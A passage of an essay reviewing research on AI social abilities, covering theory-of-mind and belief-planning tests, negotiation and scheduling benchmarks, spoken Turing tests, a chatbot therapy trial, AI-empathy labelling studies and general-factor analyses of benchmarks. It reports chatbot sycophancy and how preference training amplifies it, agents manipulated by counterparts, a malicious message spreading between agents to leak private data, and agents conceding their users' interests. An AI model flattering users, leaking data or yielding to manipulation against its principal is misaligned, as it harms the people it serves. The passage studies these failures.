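*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest improvement. Models had to create beliefs by acting instead of talking. One practice task was to make someone called Olivia believe that a laptop is in the desk drawer when it is in the filing cabinet. The solution is to put the laptop in the drawer while she watches, send her to another room, and then move it to the cabinet. On tasks that involved a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded 79.5% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the 40 people recruited for comparison, 47.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 33.6%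 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions, so we can compare how models do as onlookers and as planners. As an onlooker, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly for 84% of the tasks, compared with 77% for GPT-5, but as a planner it succeeded less than half as often as GPT-5. A good score on stories is therefore poor evidence that a model can plan what someone will believe.

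GPT-5's results varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a military base. Slater and colleagues think this may mean models lack a single general ability to model other minds. But GPT-5's scores differed by about four percentage points across settings, which chance alone could produce with 88 false-belief tasks in each. A more important limit of the test is that its characters did whatever they were told and believed only what they saw. GPT-5 had all the information it needed, as o3 did in the shown version of Moore's game.

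*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can keep track of what a partner doesn't know. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and try to pick the same word without communicating. If one is a nurse and the other a chef, the words might be "syringe", "oven", "gloves" and "house". When both know both professions, the sensible choice is "gloves", which suits either job. When only the nurse knows the other's profession, and both know this, they should choose "oven", because the chef has no reason to think of syringes. When neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "house", which has nothing to do with either job.

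Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models, which were generally smaller, did so only 20% to 30% of the time when one player knew more than the other. A common mistake was for the nurse to choose as if the chef knew as much as the nurse did. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless it was instructed to consider what its partner knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists, which may have helped it. All the players were models, so we don't know how well people would do.

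Negotiation comes closer to the hidden version of Moore's game, because each side has to discover what the other wants. In *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), pairs of AI negotiators bargained over five issues. Each negotiator had a private table showing how many points each outcome was worth to it. On one issue, both sides wanted the same thing and only had to notice. The negotiators reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but 76.6% of their deals missed the best outcome on that issue, compared with about 75% for deals picked at random from those acceptable to both sides.

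Li and colleagues then had a model read the transcripts and name each negotiator's top priority. It was right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so it was using some information from the conversation. To see where the errors came from, they gave the same transcripts to a reader with its own priorities in such deals and changed only those priorities. The reader was right 66.6% of the time when its priorities matched the negotiator's and 51.6% when they were reversed, so it was partly treating its own priorities as the negotiator's.

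People make both mistakes too, and negotiators are known for assuming conflict where there is none. Li and colleagues' results show that at least one model in use in 2026 still had the problem. They don't show whether the newest models have it, because the paper doesn't name the models used and a single model did all the reading.

### Imitated, replaced or possessed

If an AI gets the results of social skill without modeling the listener well, one can say that it imitates the skill, that it uses a different skill instead, or that it has the skill after all. Each view gives people different reasons to expect the AI to fail them in particular situations.

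The strongest evidence that AI imitates social skills without modelling other people comes from Li's negotiators. They made offers, conceded points and closed deals much as considerate people do. But they did no better than chance on the issue where they only had to notice that both sides wanted the same thing. A working model of the partner should have helped there, if anywhere. If AI is only imitating, its failures will be hard to see. The phone company's chatbot would apologise, refund the daughter and close the account, and she might give it full marks that afternoon. She would discover that the greeting was gone only when she next rang her father's number.

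Replacement fits Moore's results with human targets better. o3 changed people's choices while asking hardly any questions, and the human persuaders also succeeded far more often than their choice of facts would explain. Modelling the listener may matter less in everyday persuasion than psychologists supposed, and if so, an AI loses little by doing without it. Persuading without such a model should fail when the listener is unlike most listeners. A purchasing manager who volunteers nothing, checks every figure and uses each extra fact against the seller is quite close to Moore's programmed target. Invented details would also cause trouble once someone asked the company to honour them.

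Someone who thinks AI has the skill can reply that we judge people by what they do. We decide that a colleague understands others without examining her brain, and we don't conclude that the people who lost most of their games against Moore's program lack theory of mind. By the same standard, a model that can reliably arrange what Olivia will believe has at least part of the ability. The trend with model size also supports this view. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* cites a study of 41 open models, which found that larger ones were more sensitive to what characters in a story know.

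The practical danger of this view is assuming that a skill shown in tests will also appear at work. Llama-3.1-8B needed reminders of what people knew, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes needed instructions to consider its partner. A manager who believed the chatbot had this skill, like one who called its software "empathy", would see no reason to add such reminders. The tests also mostly cover who knows what, so success on them is little evidence of an ability to recognize grief or pride.

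These views conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different parts of the work. GPT-5 seems able to track who has seen what, at least when all the relevant information is in view. In persuasion, o3 mostly used a substitute for modeling other minds. The evidence is weakest that AI can find out what a particular person wants. A company could test this itself by giving its chatbot a hundred practice customers, each with a wish like the daughter's that they mention only if asked, and counting how often the chatbot asks before closing the account.

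## Speech, long acquaintance, conflicting interests and the wish for a human

Chatbots do well in short typed exchanges with strangers, but someone whose father has just died might rather call the phone company than type. A system that answers the call has to get its tone of voice right as well as its words, and it has to reply almost at once, perhaps while the caller is crying or talking over it.

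### Speech

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a Turing test on nine systems that listen and reply in speech. They were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and six Chinese systems, including Kimi-K1.5 and Qwen3. In a recording studio, 28 volunteers chatted with the systems for 20 to 60 seconds at a time about everyday matters such as a bad exam result or what to have for dinner. Another 397 people then listened online to recordings in which the second speaker was either a machine or a person, and said which they thought it was.

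Every system was much less likely than a real person to be judged human. In English, listeners judged real people to be human 86.7% of the time, but the most convincing system, Kimi-K1.5, only 30.8% of the time. The figure was 25.9% for GPT-4o, 22.9% for Claude and 6.7% for Qwen3, the lowest. In Chinese, it was 70.0% for real people and 23.0% for the best system.

GPT-4.5 passed for human in typed games only when it had a character to play. In speech, the researchers gave the systems a role in most of the conversations, such as a taxi driver or the speaker's mother, so the lack of a character doesn't explain the failure. The choice of models may explain part of it. GPT-4o, for example, had also imitated people poorly in writing, though without a character to play.

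The recordings themselves give better evidence that speech was a problem. Annotators rated them on 18 features, and the systems came close to people at remembering what the other speaker had said, making sense and pronouncing words correctly. They fell short in rhythm and intonation, stressed the wrong words or none, and seldom said "um" or took an audible breath. Their voices conveyed emotion less well than their words did.

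The wording also had flaws. The systems agreed, thanked and apologised too much, and they sounded like written prose. For example, when a speaker mentioned a five-day trip around Korea, a system might call it an absolutely amazing choice.

Li, Gao and colleagues also had two text-to-speech programs read scripts, some adapted from real conversations and some written by GPT-4o to sound like everyday talk. In English, listeners took these recordings for human 25.6% and 37.8% of the time. The better of the two passed as human more often than any of the nine systems, which suggests that more natural wording helps. But it still passed less than half as often as real people did, so listeners must have been able to tell from the voice.

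A phone call would probably be harder for the systems than this test. The researchers threw out recordings in which a system revealed what it was, and evened out the pauses between speakers. They also left out many human conversations in which people interrupted each other, because many of the systems couldn't do that.

A phone company has no good reason to disguise its chatbot, and a voice can sound artificial and still be soothing. But some of the faults that revealed the systems to be machines would matter even to a caller who already knew she was talking to one. If she says that her father has died and hears a bright, evenly paced "I'm so sorry to hear that", the tone may keep the words from comforting her.

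The nine systems date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers had collected these judgements by September 2025, so newer voice systems may well do better. Li, Gao and colleagues also trained a program to rate recordings on the 18 features and then decide whether the speaker was a person. It was right 96% of the time, compared with 73% for human listeners. A developer could use a program like this to score a system's speech during training. That is a reason to expect fast progress, because Karpathy argues that AI improves fastest at whatever developers can score automatically. Listeners may improve as well. Those most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those least familiar.

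The researchers also checked whether systems that reasoned better about audio sounded more human, and found almost no correlation (0.05). One would expect a higher correlation if social skill were a sign of general ability, but a comparison of only four systems is weak evidence.

### Long acquaintance

Unlike a condolence letter, which only has to work once, a therapist or a friend has to be good company for months. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 of them used it through a phone app. They could answer its questions about how they felt or start a conversation whenever they needed one. Among those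 with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average. Participants also said they could trust Therabot and communicate with it about as well as with a mental health professional.

These results are impressive, but the comparison group was on a waiting list, as Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) notes. Depression often eases without treatment, so we can't attribute the whole 51% reduction to Therabot. If symptoms in the waiting-list group had fallen by 20%, for example, Therabot would have added 31 percentage points. People on a waiting list also know they aren't getting help, and the hope of getting better can improve how people feel. The trial is good evidence that Therabot is better than waiting, but it didn't test whether Therabot is as good as a therapist, and that comparison is based on what users said about trust.

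Even so, the trial measured symptoms, which is a much more demanding test than asking people to rate a paragraph for kindness. The trial is some of the best evidence that an AI system can get results people usually get through social skill.

The evidence about Therabot may not apply to the chatbots that most people talk to. Therabot's designers built it to use established methods of treatment. They point out in Psychiatric News that companion chatbots can be highly engaging, but that nobody has trained or evaluated them to treat illness. In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (2025), Dora Zhao, who studies AI companions for her doctorate, mentions that she and her colleagues found that people who interacted with companions on Character.AI tended to have lower well-being, though users said the companions offered emotional support and eased loneliness. The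 research relied on surveys, so the companions may have made people unhappy, or unhappy people may have sought them out.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026), the psychologist Mark Thornton explains AI's empathy by comparing it to the wisdom of crowds, which also suggests why long acquaintance might be difficult. At a livestock fair in 1906, the statistician Francis Galton had hundreds of people guess an animal's weight, and the average was very close because individual errors cancelled out. Thornton thinks language models do something similar with the consolation people have written, smoothing away what is clumsy or odd in any one person's attempt.

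If he is right, a stranger should get a very good reply, because the best guess about someone unknown is whatever suits most people. A friend has the advantage of knowing how one person differs from most people. The daughter's oldest friend might know that she makes jokes when she is close to tears, and that the right response is to laugh and stay for another hour. A chatbot can store what a user tells it, but people don't tell it everything about themselves, and there are some things about themselves that they don't know.

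### Agreement that does no good

The chatbots in the Stanford study sided with users more often than people did. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreement that pleases users at their own expense. Preference training can produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody wants one.

Suppose a customer has shouted at a shop assistant over a correct bill. The people comparing replies see two that are equally good, except that one takes her side, and they choose that one 60% of the time. Developers usually fit the reward model so that the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds of the choice, here ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If training then finds the ideal balance between high scores and the cost of drift, which β sets, it multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by

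(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

Suppose the chatbot was equally likely to write either reply before this training. With β at 1, it would flatter the customer 60% of the time, as often as the raters preferred it. That would rise to 69% with β at 0.5 and 98% with β at 0.1. The 60% is made up, and real training doesn't reach the ideal balance. But the calculation shows how a slight preference among raters can become something a chatbot does nearly every time.

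A single flattering reply might do the customer little harm. But suppose the daughter is quarrelling with her brother over their father's house and tells a chatbot about it every evening. She gives only her side, and the chatbot agrees with her every time. A friend who had met the brother might have told her by the second week that he had a point.

Thornton worries about this kind of spiral, in which people come to prefer a chatbot that always takes their side and drift away from everyone else. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, adds in the same Association for Psychological Science article that people who always turn to AI may not learn to cope by themselves. Both describe risks, and neither gives a measure of how common the harm is. The Therabot results at least suggest that regular conversations with a chatbot designed for treatment can do good.

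### Conflicting interests

Agreeableness causes a different problem when an AI acts for someone. The daughter might send an AI agent of her own to get her refund from the phone company. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) covers 18 kinds of dispute that people might send an agent to settle, from billing errors and delayed flights to salaries and shared restaurant bills. The other side is an institution in 13 of them.

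Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) is a test of how well agents look after their users' interests. In one half, an agent buys a product from an AI seller. Each side has a private limit, the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will take, and the buyer's score is the share of the gap between these limits that it secures:

(buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

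If the buyer would pay up to £100 and the seller would take £60, a price of £80 scores 0.5 and a price of £98 scores 0.05. In the other half, an agent arranges a meeting with another person's agent. The two calendars share at least three free slots, but the slots that suit one side best suit the other least, and the other agent's first request always clashes with something in the user's calendar.

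Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each nearly always closed a deal or booked a meeting, so they did almost perfectly on the usual measure, task completion. But as buyers, all four scored at or near zero because they accepted prices close to the most their users would pay. They did better at scheduling, though on average they still got less than half of what was available.

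To separate luck from skill, Microsoft also compared each decision with what a competent representative would have done, such as checking the calendar first, opening with the user's favourite option and conceding only when better options had run out. As a buyer, GPT-4.1 was both careless and unsuccessful in 95% of tasks. The other three models looked up what they needed and made counter-offers, but still got a poor price in roughly 90% of tasks. A user reading one of their transcripts might well think that the agent had bargained hard.

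The seller was also an AI, always Gemini 3 Flash, so the results don't show that AI is a soft negotiator in general. When Gemini 3 Flash played both roles, it gave up nearly everything as buyer and gained it as seller, even though Microsoft had set the buyer to use more reasoning. The seller did have the advantage of making the first offer, which was always above the buyer's limit. After an offer it can't accept, a buyer may treat the first acceptable price as a success. Repeating the test with the buyer making the first offer would show how much this matters.

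Instructions to consult every source and press for the best outcome helped only somewhat, raising GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 as a buyer and 0.21 at scheduling but doing almost nothing for GPT-4.1. In another version, the other party tried to manipulate the agent. When scheduling meetings, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused manipulative requests with any regularity, and the other three agents ended up with much worse meeting times. Agents seem worse at recognising a hostile request when it looks like ordinary courtesy.

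Some of the meeting requesters also tried to extract private details from the user's calendar. Microsoft does not report how often they succeeded. In its earlier experiment with a network of agents, a single malicious message spread from agent to agent and caused them to disclose private data. In an earlier simulated marketplace, agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time.

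Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trace the problem to preference training and related methods, which reward a chatbot for being open, agreeable and keen to reach consensus. People want this when they are the only other party to the conversation, but once someone with opposing interests joins in, the same habits lead an agent to reveal too much and concede too soon. The small model they studied opened below its target price in only 3% of its negotiations as a buyer, though further training on bargaining raised this to 78%.

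Sycophancy and weak bargaining may have the same cause, though they harm different people. The AI is too agreeable, whether towards its user or towards the person its user is bargaining with. This also helps explain why AI could persuade strangers better than champion debaters did, yet bargain so badly. The AI persuaders had one goal and nothing to give up, so being agreeable didn't hurt their results.

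Microsoft scored the agents against the best possible deal rather than against people, so we don't know how much better an ordinary person would do. Many people hate haggling and pay the asking price. Each task in the test is also a single encounter between parties with no history. Microsoft acknowledges that pushing hard for a convenient time could be the wrong choice when the other person is a senior executive whose goodwill the user needs.

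### The wish for a human

A customer may also want to deal with a person, however well the machine does. Researchers have tested this by giving people the same text with different labels. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-generated replies about their own emotional experiences. Participants found a reply more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it, when they were told it came from a person rather than an AI. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care.

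In one of the studies, labeling a reply as human rather than AI raised ratings of empathy by 0.34 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, then about 60% of the time, a randomly chosen participant who believed a person had replied would give a higher rating than one who believed an AI had. Zhao repeated this study as a class project, with 272 participants and a newer model, and found a somewhat larger effect of 0.47.

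Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, expected the same result but mostly did not find it. They used 100 pieces of advice to a friend whose relationship was in trouble, half written by people and half by GPT-4. In their first experiment, with 641 participants, the AI-written advice scored higher for overall quality and for two of three kinds of empathy, whatever its label. The label had no statistically significant effect.

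| | Rubin and colleagues' study that Zhao repeated | Festor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whose trouble it was | The participant's own | An imagined friend's |
| What participants read | One reply, after waiting 60 seconds | Five pieces of advice in a row |
| Who really wrote it | Always an AI | An AI or a person |
| What "human" meant | Another participant had just written to them | A person had written the advice at some point |

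These differences in design probably explain much of the disagreement. In Rubin's study, people who saw the "human" label believed that a stranger had spent the last minute thinking about their problem. In Festor's, the label only showed where advice for somebody else had come from. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) fits this explanation. The 556 participants in its four experiments also judged replies to other people's experiences, and they preferred AI's replies even when they knew which ones AI had written.

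In Festor's first experiment, the researchers excluded 288 of the original 931 participants because they couldn't remember what they had been told about authorship. Among the rest, advice labeled "AI" got lower average ratings than advice labeled "human" on all four measures, whether AI or a human had written it. The gaps were small, between 0.04 and 0.22 points on a five-point scale.

In their second experiment, with 500 participants, Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a person or a robot. This time the "AI" label lowered ratings of overall quality by 0.31 points, or 0.26 standard deviations, and of emotional empathy by 0.33 points. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) found a similar drop, of 0.27 standard deviations, in how empathic medical advice seemed. The label "human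 + AI" lowered ratings just as much, so a doctor who mentions using AI might seem no warmer than the AI alone.

An AI label therefore seems to carry a modest penalty, at least when people notice it. Whether it matters depends on how much better the AI's text is. In Festor's second experiment, AI-written advice led by 0.53 standard deviations in overall quality, about twice the penalty. For emotional empathy, meaning the sense that the writer shares the reader's feelings, the AI's text had no lead, so the label made the difference. The bereaved daughter might find an AI's letter well written and helpful but still not believe that anyone was sorry.

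People's choices show the wish for a human more clearly than their ratings do. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined a painful event, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. They then chose a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and received a reply that really came from that source. They chose the human deck more often, but when they chose AI, they rated the replies higher and said they felt more heard.

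The human writers in the early experiments were undergraduate research assistants, so AI's lead was perhaps unsurprising. In a later experiment, Wenger and colleagues used replies from crisis responders and from other people whose empathy had impressed earlier raters. In the last experiment, participants sought replies about events in their own lives. A remaining weakness is that participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so AI was rated only when someone was willing to try it.

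Ong attributes the preference to what a person gives up to offer empathy. A friend who stays on the phone for an hour gives up that hour, and the call also builds a relationship in which each can turn to the other later. A chatbot gives up nothing, and there is no later favour to return. The appearance of effort doesn't seem to be enough, because Wenger's participants thought the AI's replies had taken more effort than the human ones and still preferred the human deck. In their review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) note that people prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it.

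Signing a chatbot's letters with a human name is dishonest, and it could also make customers value letters written by people less. Rubin and colleagues found that participants thought a reply was less empathic and supportive when they suspected the person who sent it of using AI. If most customers came to suspect every kind letter, an agent who had written one herself would get less credit for it.

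### Are these skills durable?

Maria Flynn, who runs the nonprofit Jobs for the Future, calls relationship building, conflict resolution and the ability to motivate people "durable skills". In the Los Angeles Times story on skills that AI can't match, she says they keep their value through economic and technological change, and that employers ask for good communicators even when hiring for technical jobs such as IT support. Current demand for these skills doesn't show that AI won't acquire them. In 2013, social intelligence seemed safe from automation for much the same reason.

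Marco Iansiti gives a better example from his time in hospital, when a nurse's company meant a great deal to him. He says he would not have let a robot take her place. Better technology might not change his mind, because part of what he valued was that she was a person. The experiments with labels and card decks suggest that many people feel the same way about comfort, at least, though they may care less about having a human handle a refund.

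Such a preference could weaken as people get used to AI. Festor and colleagues suggest this may already be happening, as one possible reason they found so little penalty. The preference also protects jobs only if people act on it. Wenger's participants gave up nothing by choosing the human deck, while a customer who insists on speaking to a person may spend half an hour on hold, and the company decides how many people answer the phones. Iansiti hopes AI will take over hospital paperwork and leave nurses more time for patients, but a hospital could also use the time saved to employ fewer nurses.

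## Whether abilities rise together across tests

If AI that is good at a few things becomes good at most things, models that do well on one kind of test should usually do well on others. Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. He proposed that a single hidden quantity, which he called *g*, for general intelligence, influenced all of these scores.

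In people, this general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Researchers still dispute what causes it. Spearman thought of *g* as something like mental energy. Others, beginning with Godfrey Thomson in 1916, have argued that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores rise together because the tests share some of these abilities. On Thomson's account, the general factor is a real pattern in the scores, but no single ability produces it.

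### One scale for models and tests

Comparing AI models in this way is awkward because tests wear out. Recent models find the old tests trivial and old models would score nothing on the recent ones, so the two seldom have informative scores on the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues got round this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by placing models and benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, on one scale. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D, and the expected score is

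score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability around that point. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 33% for GPT-4o and 88% for GPT-5.

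A computer estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty by searching for the values that best reproduce the known scores, since neither can be observed directly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. Models tested on both an older benchmark and a newer one make it possible to place the two on the same scale. Epoch AI, the research organisation where most of the team works, uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates continuously and reports on a more readable scale.

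The formula assumes that one number is enough to describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false but chose for simplicity. The existence of the index is therefore no evidence that models have a single general ability, although its success at predicting scores is some evidence. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on average. Some of the errors formed a pattern. Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted there.

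A simpler check is whether different benchmarks rank the same models in the same order. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Elsewhere, the same Epoch AI page lists the number of benchmarks as 15 and swaps the two category figures, apparently by mistake.) On these figures, a programming test predicts how models will rank in mathematics nearly as well as another mathematics test does.

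### Old models and new ones

Epoch warns that such correlations depend heavily on which models took the tests. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. The invented scores below show how much the choice of models can matter.

| Model | Mathematics | Consoling the bereaved |
|---|---|---|
| Old A | 10 | 10 |
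| Old B | 10 | 30 |
| Old C | 30 | 10 |
| Old D | 30 | 30 |
| New A | 70 | 70 |
| New B | 70 | 90 |
| New C | 90 | 70 |
| New D | 90 | 90 |

Across all eight models, scores for mathematics and for consoling people have a correlation of 0.9, but this comes entirely from the gap between the old and new models. There is no correlation within either group, so the 0.9 alone doesn't show that the two tasks draw on the same ability. Knowing that a new model scored 90 in mathematics, for example, doesn't help predict whether it scored 70 or 90 at consoling people.

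Developers could have produced that gap by improving one ability that both tests need. Or one team could have worked on mathematics while another collected letters of condolence, without either effort helping the other. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls these possibilities the "deep" and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makthe model better at all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all, so benchmark scores would look much the same as in the deep world.

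Comparing only models of the same age would remove the gap between generations, but scores might still rise together across tests without one skill helping with another, because a developer with more money can train its models more on every task.

Real scores stay correlated after researchers adjust for release date. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, one dimension accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, and for 77% after subtracting the trend over time. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 entries from a public leaderboard in July 2026, with scores on 12 benchmarks. Some entries were the same model at different reasoning settings. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, or 59.6% after adjusting for release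 date. The size of that drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

Adjusting for date can also remove too much. If a single general ability has been improving over time, the adjustment subtracts that improvement along with everything else that changed. The 59.6% is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of the general factor is real.

In his master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle. The average correlation between scores on different kinds of puzzle fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when he controlled for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Because this factor tracked model size, Kearns argued that it mostly reflected size and shouldn't count as a capability.

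Kearns's own method allowed size to influence several abilities and rescaled the scores to undo their S-shaped curve. It found three factors instead of one dominant factor, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Rescaling without adjusting for size gave almost the same result: 41%, 37% and 14%. The rescaling therefore seems to have split the general factor, while accounting for size added almost nothing. His method predicted scores on unseen puzzles somewhat better than the main alternative, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

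Whether size is a rival explanation to general ability is also debatable. If making a network larger improves its logic, date arithmetic and grasp of sarcasm together, an optimist will call this general improvement. A sceptic can reply that a larger network has room for more separate skills, and the correlations are consistent with both views.

### What Claude models have in common

Epoch AI looked for separate dimensions in benchmark scores to see whether they reflected anything besides general capability. The first dimension accounted for about half the variation, and every benchmark counted positively towards it. The second was only borderline significant when compared with random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer and office tasks, but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the top five models were all Claude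 models and the bottom five were all from OpenAI.

Epoch treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had concentrated on programming tasks that take many steps. Its models became excellent at those tasks but not exceptional at advanced mathematics, although one might have expected them to excel at both if a single ability governed both. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, because general improvement would make much of that data unnecessary. But it allows that training on specialised data might carry over well to other tasks.

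In the contingent world, AI could still become good at most things. Developers could keep adding tasks to training, but "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". Progress would depend on continued investment, and a model's success at one task would be weak evidence of its ability at tasks nobody had spent money on.

Epoch suggests testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual that models could not have seen in training. If scores on it still rose with general capability, the deep explanation would be more plausible. But without knowing the training data, outsiders can't tell what would be unusual for a model.

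### How many abilities there are

Researchers have found anywhere from one general factor to eight factors, partly because they use different rules for deciding when a factor is large enough to count. Zhu used a strict rule, counting a factor only if it was larger than random numbers would produce. Each of the 12 benchmarks contributes one unit of variation. The largest factor accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units, above its threshold of 1.79, and the next accounted for 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so only one factor counted. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports a single factor, which accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Its data come from the leaderboard that Zhu used, so the two results are not fully independent.

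Zhu also reviews earlier studies that reached different answers. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, using 29 models and 27 tasks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) treats benchmarks like the questions in a personality test and models like the people answering them. It found eight factors, using 60 models, 44 benchmarks and a more lenient rule.

A second factor that is too small to pass the strict rule may still contain useful information. Zhu tested this by hiding each benchmark in turn and predicting its scores from the others. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, a single average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, while three factors accounted for 81%. The single average did better when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods, but those methods fitted less well overall. A single number captured most of the differences between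 models, but probably not all.

A single ability score fits test results much less well when people and models are on the same scale. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, whereas many models have shown the opposite pattern. If a person scores above 50% on the puzzles and below 50% on the science questions, Ho's formula implies that the puzzles are easier. A model with the reverse scores would imply the opposite, so the formula can't fit both.

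Researchers therefore extended Epoch's approach in 2026 to include groups of people as test-takers and to cover four abilities, which they called fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks), and legacy question-answering. The data were too sparse to produce a single answer until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything. These four abilities are therefore tentative, but the argument against a single scale for people and AI doesn't depend on them.

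### Where social skill fits

None of these analyses can settle whether social skill belongs to the same dimension as mathematics and programming, because they include so few social tests. Ho and colleagues list 38 benchmarks, and none appears from its name to test empathy, persuasion or negotiation. A statistical analysis can't reveal an ability that no test measures, and with only one test, it would be hard to separate the ability from the quirks of that test.

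Two tests in the other collections come a little closer to testing social skills. Snarks, one of the puzzles Kearns analysed, requires a model to detect sarcasm. It grouped most strongly with tasks that need common sense about causes or a feel for the meaning of words, and those tasks were also linked to logical reasoning. This suggests that recognising sarcasm is not entirely separate from other abilities. In Zhu's collection, τ²-Bench, a test of AI agents in conversation, stood apart from the other three tests of paid work. Conversation may be the reason, but the estimates for τ²-Bench were also the least certain.

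*PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it gives several social tests to the same models. The tests use 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Models read the original post and two replies, and had to pick the reply that had earned a delta. They also read the post with one of the replies and had to predict the belief, emotion and intention the person would express next, choosing from four options each time.

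| Percentage correct | Persuasive reply | Belief | Emotion | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 64.0 | 66.0 | 25.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 75.0 | 71.8 | 35.8 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 76.0 | 80.5 | 41.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 83.0 | 59.0 | 80.5 |
| Average of three people | 60.0 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 72.5 |

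Larger models in both the Qwen family and Google's Gemma family did better on all four tests, as one would expect if social skill rose with general capability. DeepSeek V4-Pro was an exception on one test, picking the persuasive reply 62% of the time, compared with 69% for its predecessor. That difference could well be chance, since the test used only 200 discussions, and V4-Pro did better than its predecessor on the other three tests.

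Scores on the four tests did not rise perfectly together. Across all the models' published scores, predicting beliefs correlates at about 0.92 with predicting intentions, but only at about 0.54 with picking the persuasive reply. Noise in the 200-question test would lower the second figure somewhat. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat "social skill" as one ability, let alone as the same ability that all other tasks require. Judging which of two replies will persuade is also easier than writing a persuasive one, and replies that earned a delta were 56% longer on average, so a model could have got some answers right by picking the longer reply.

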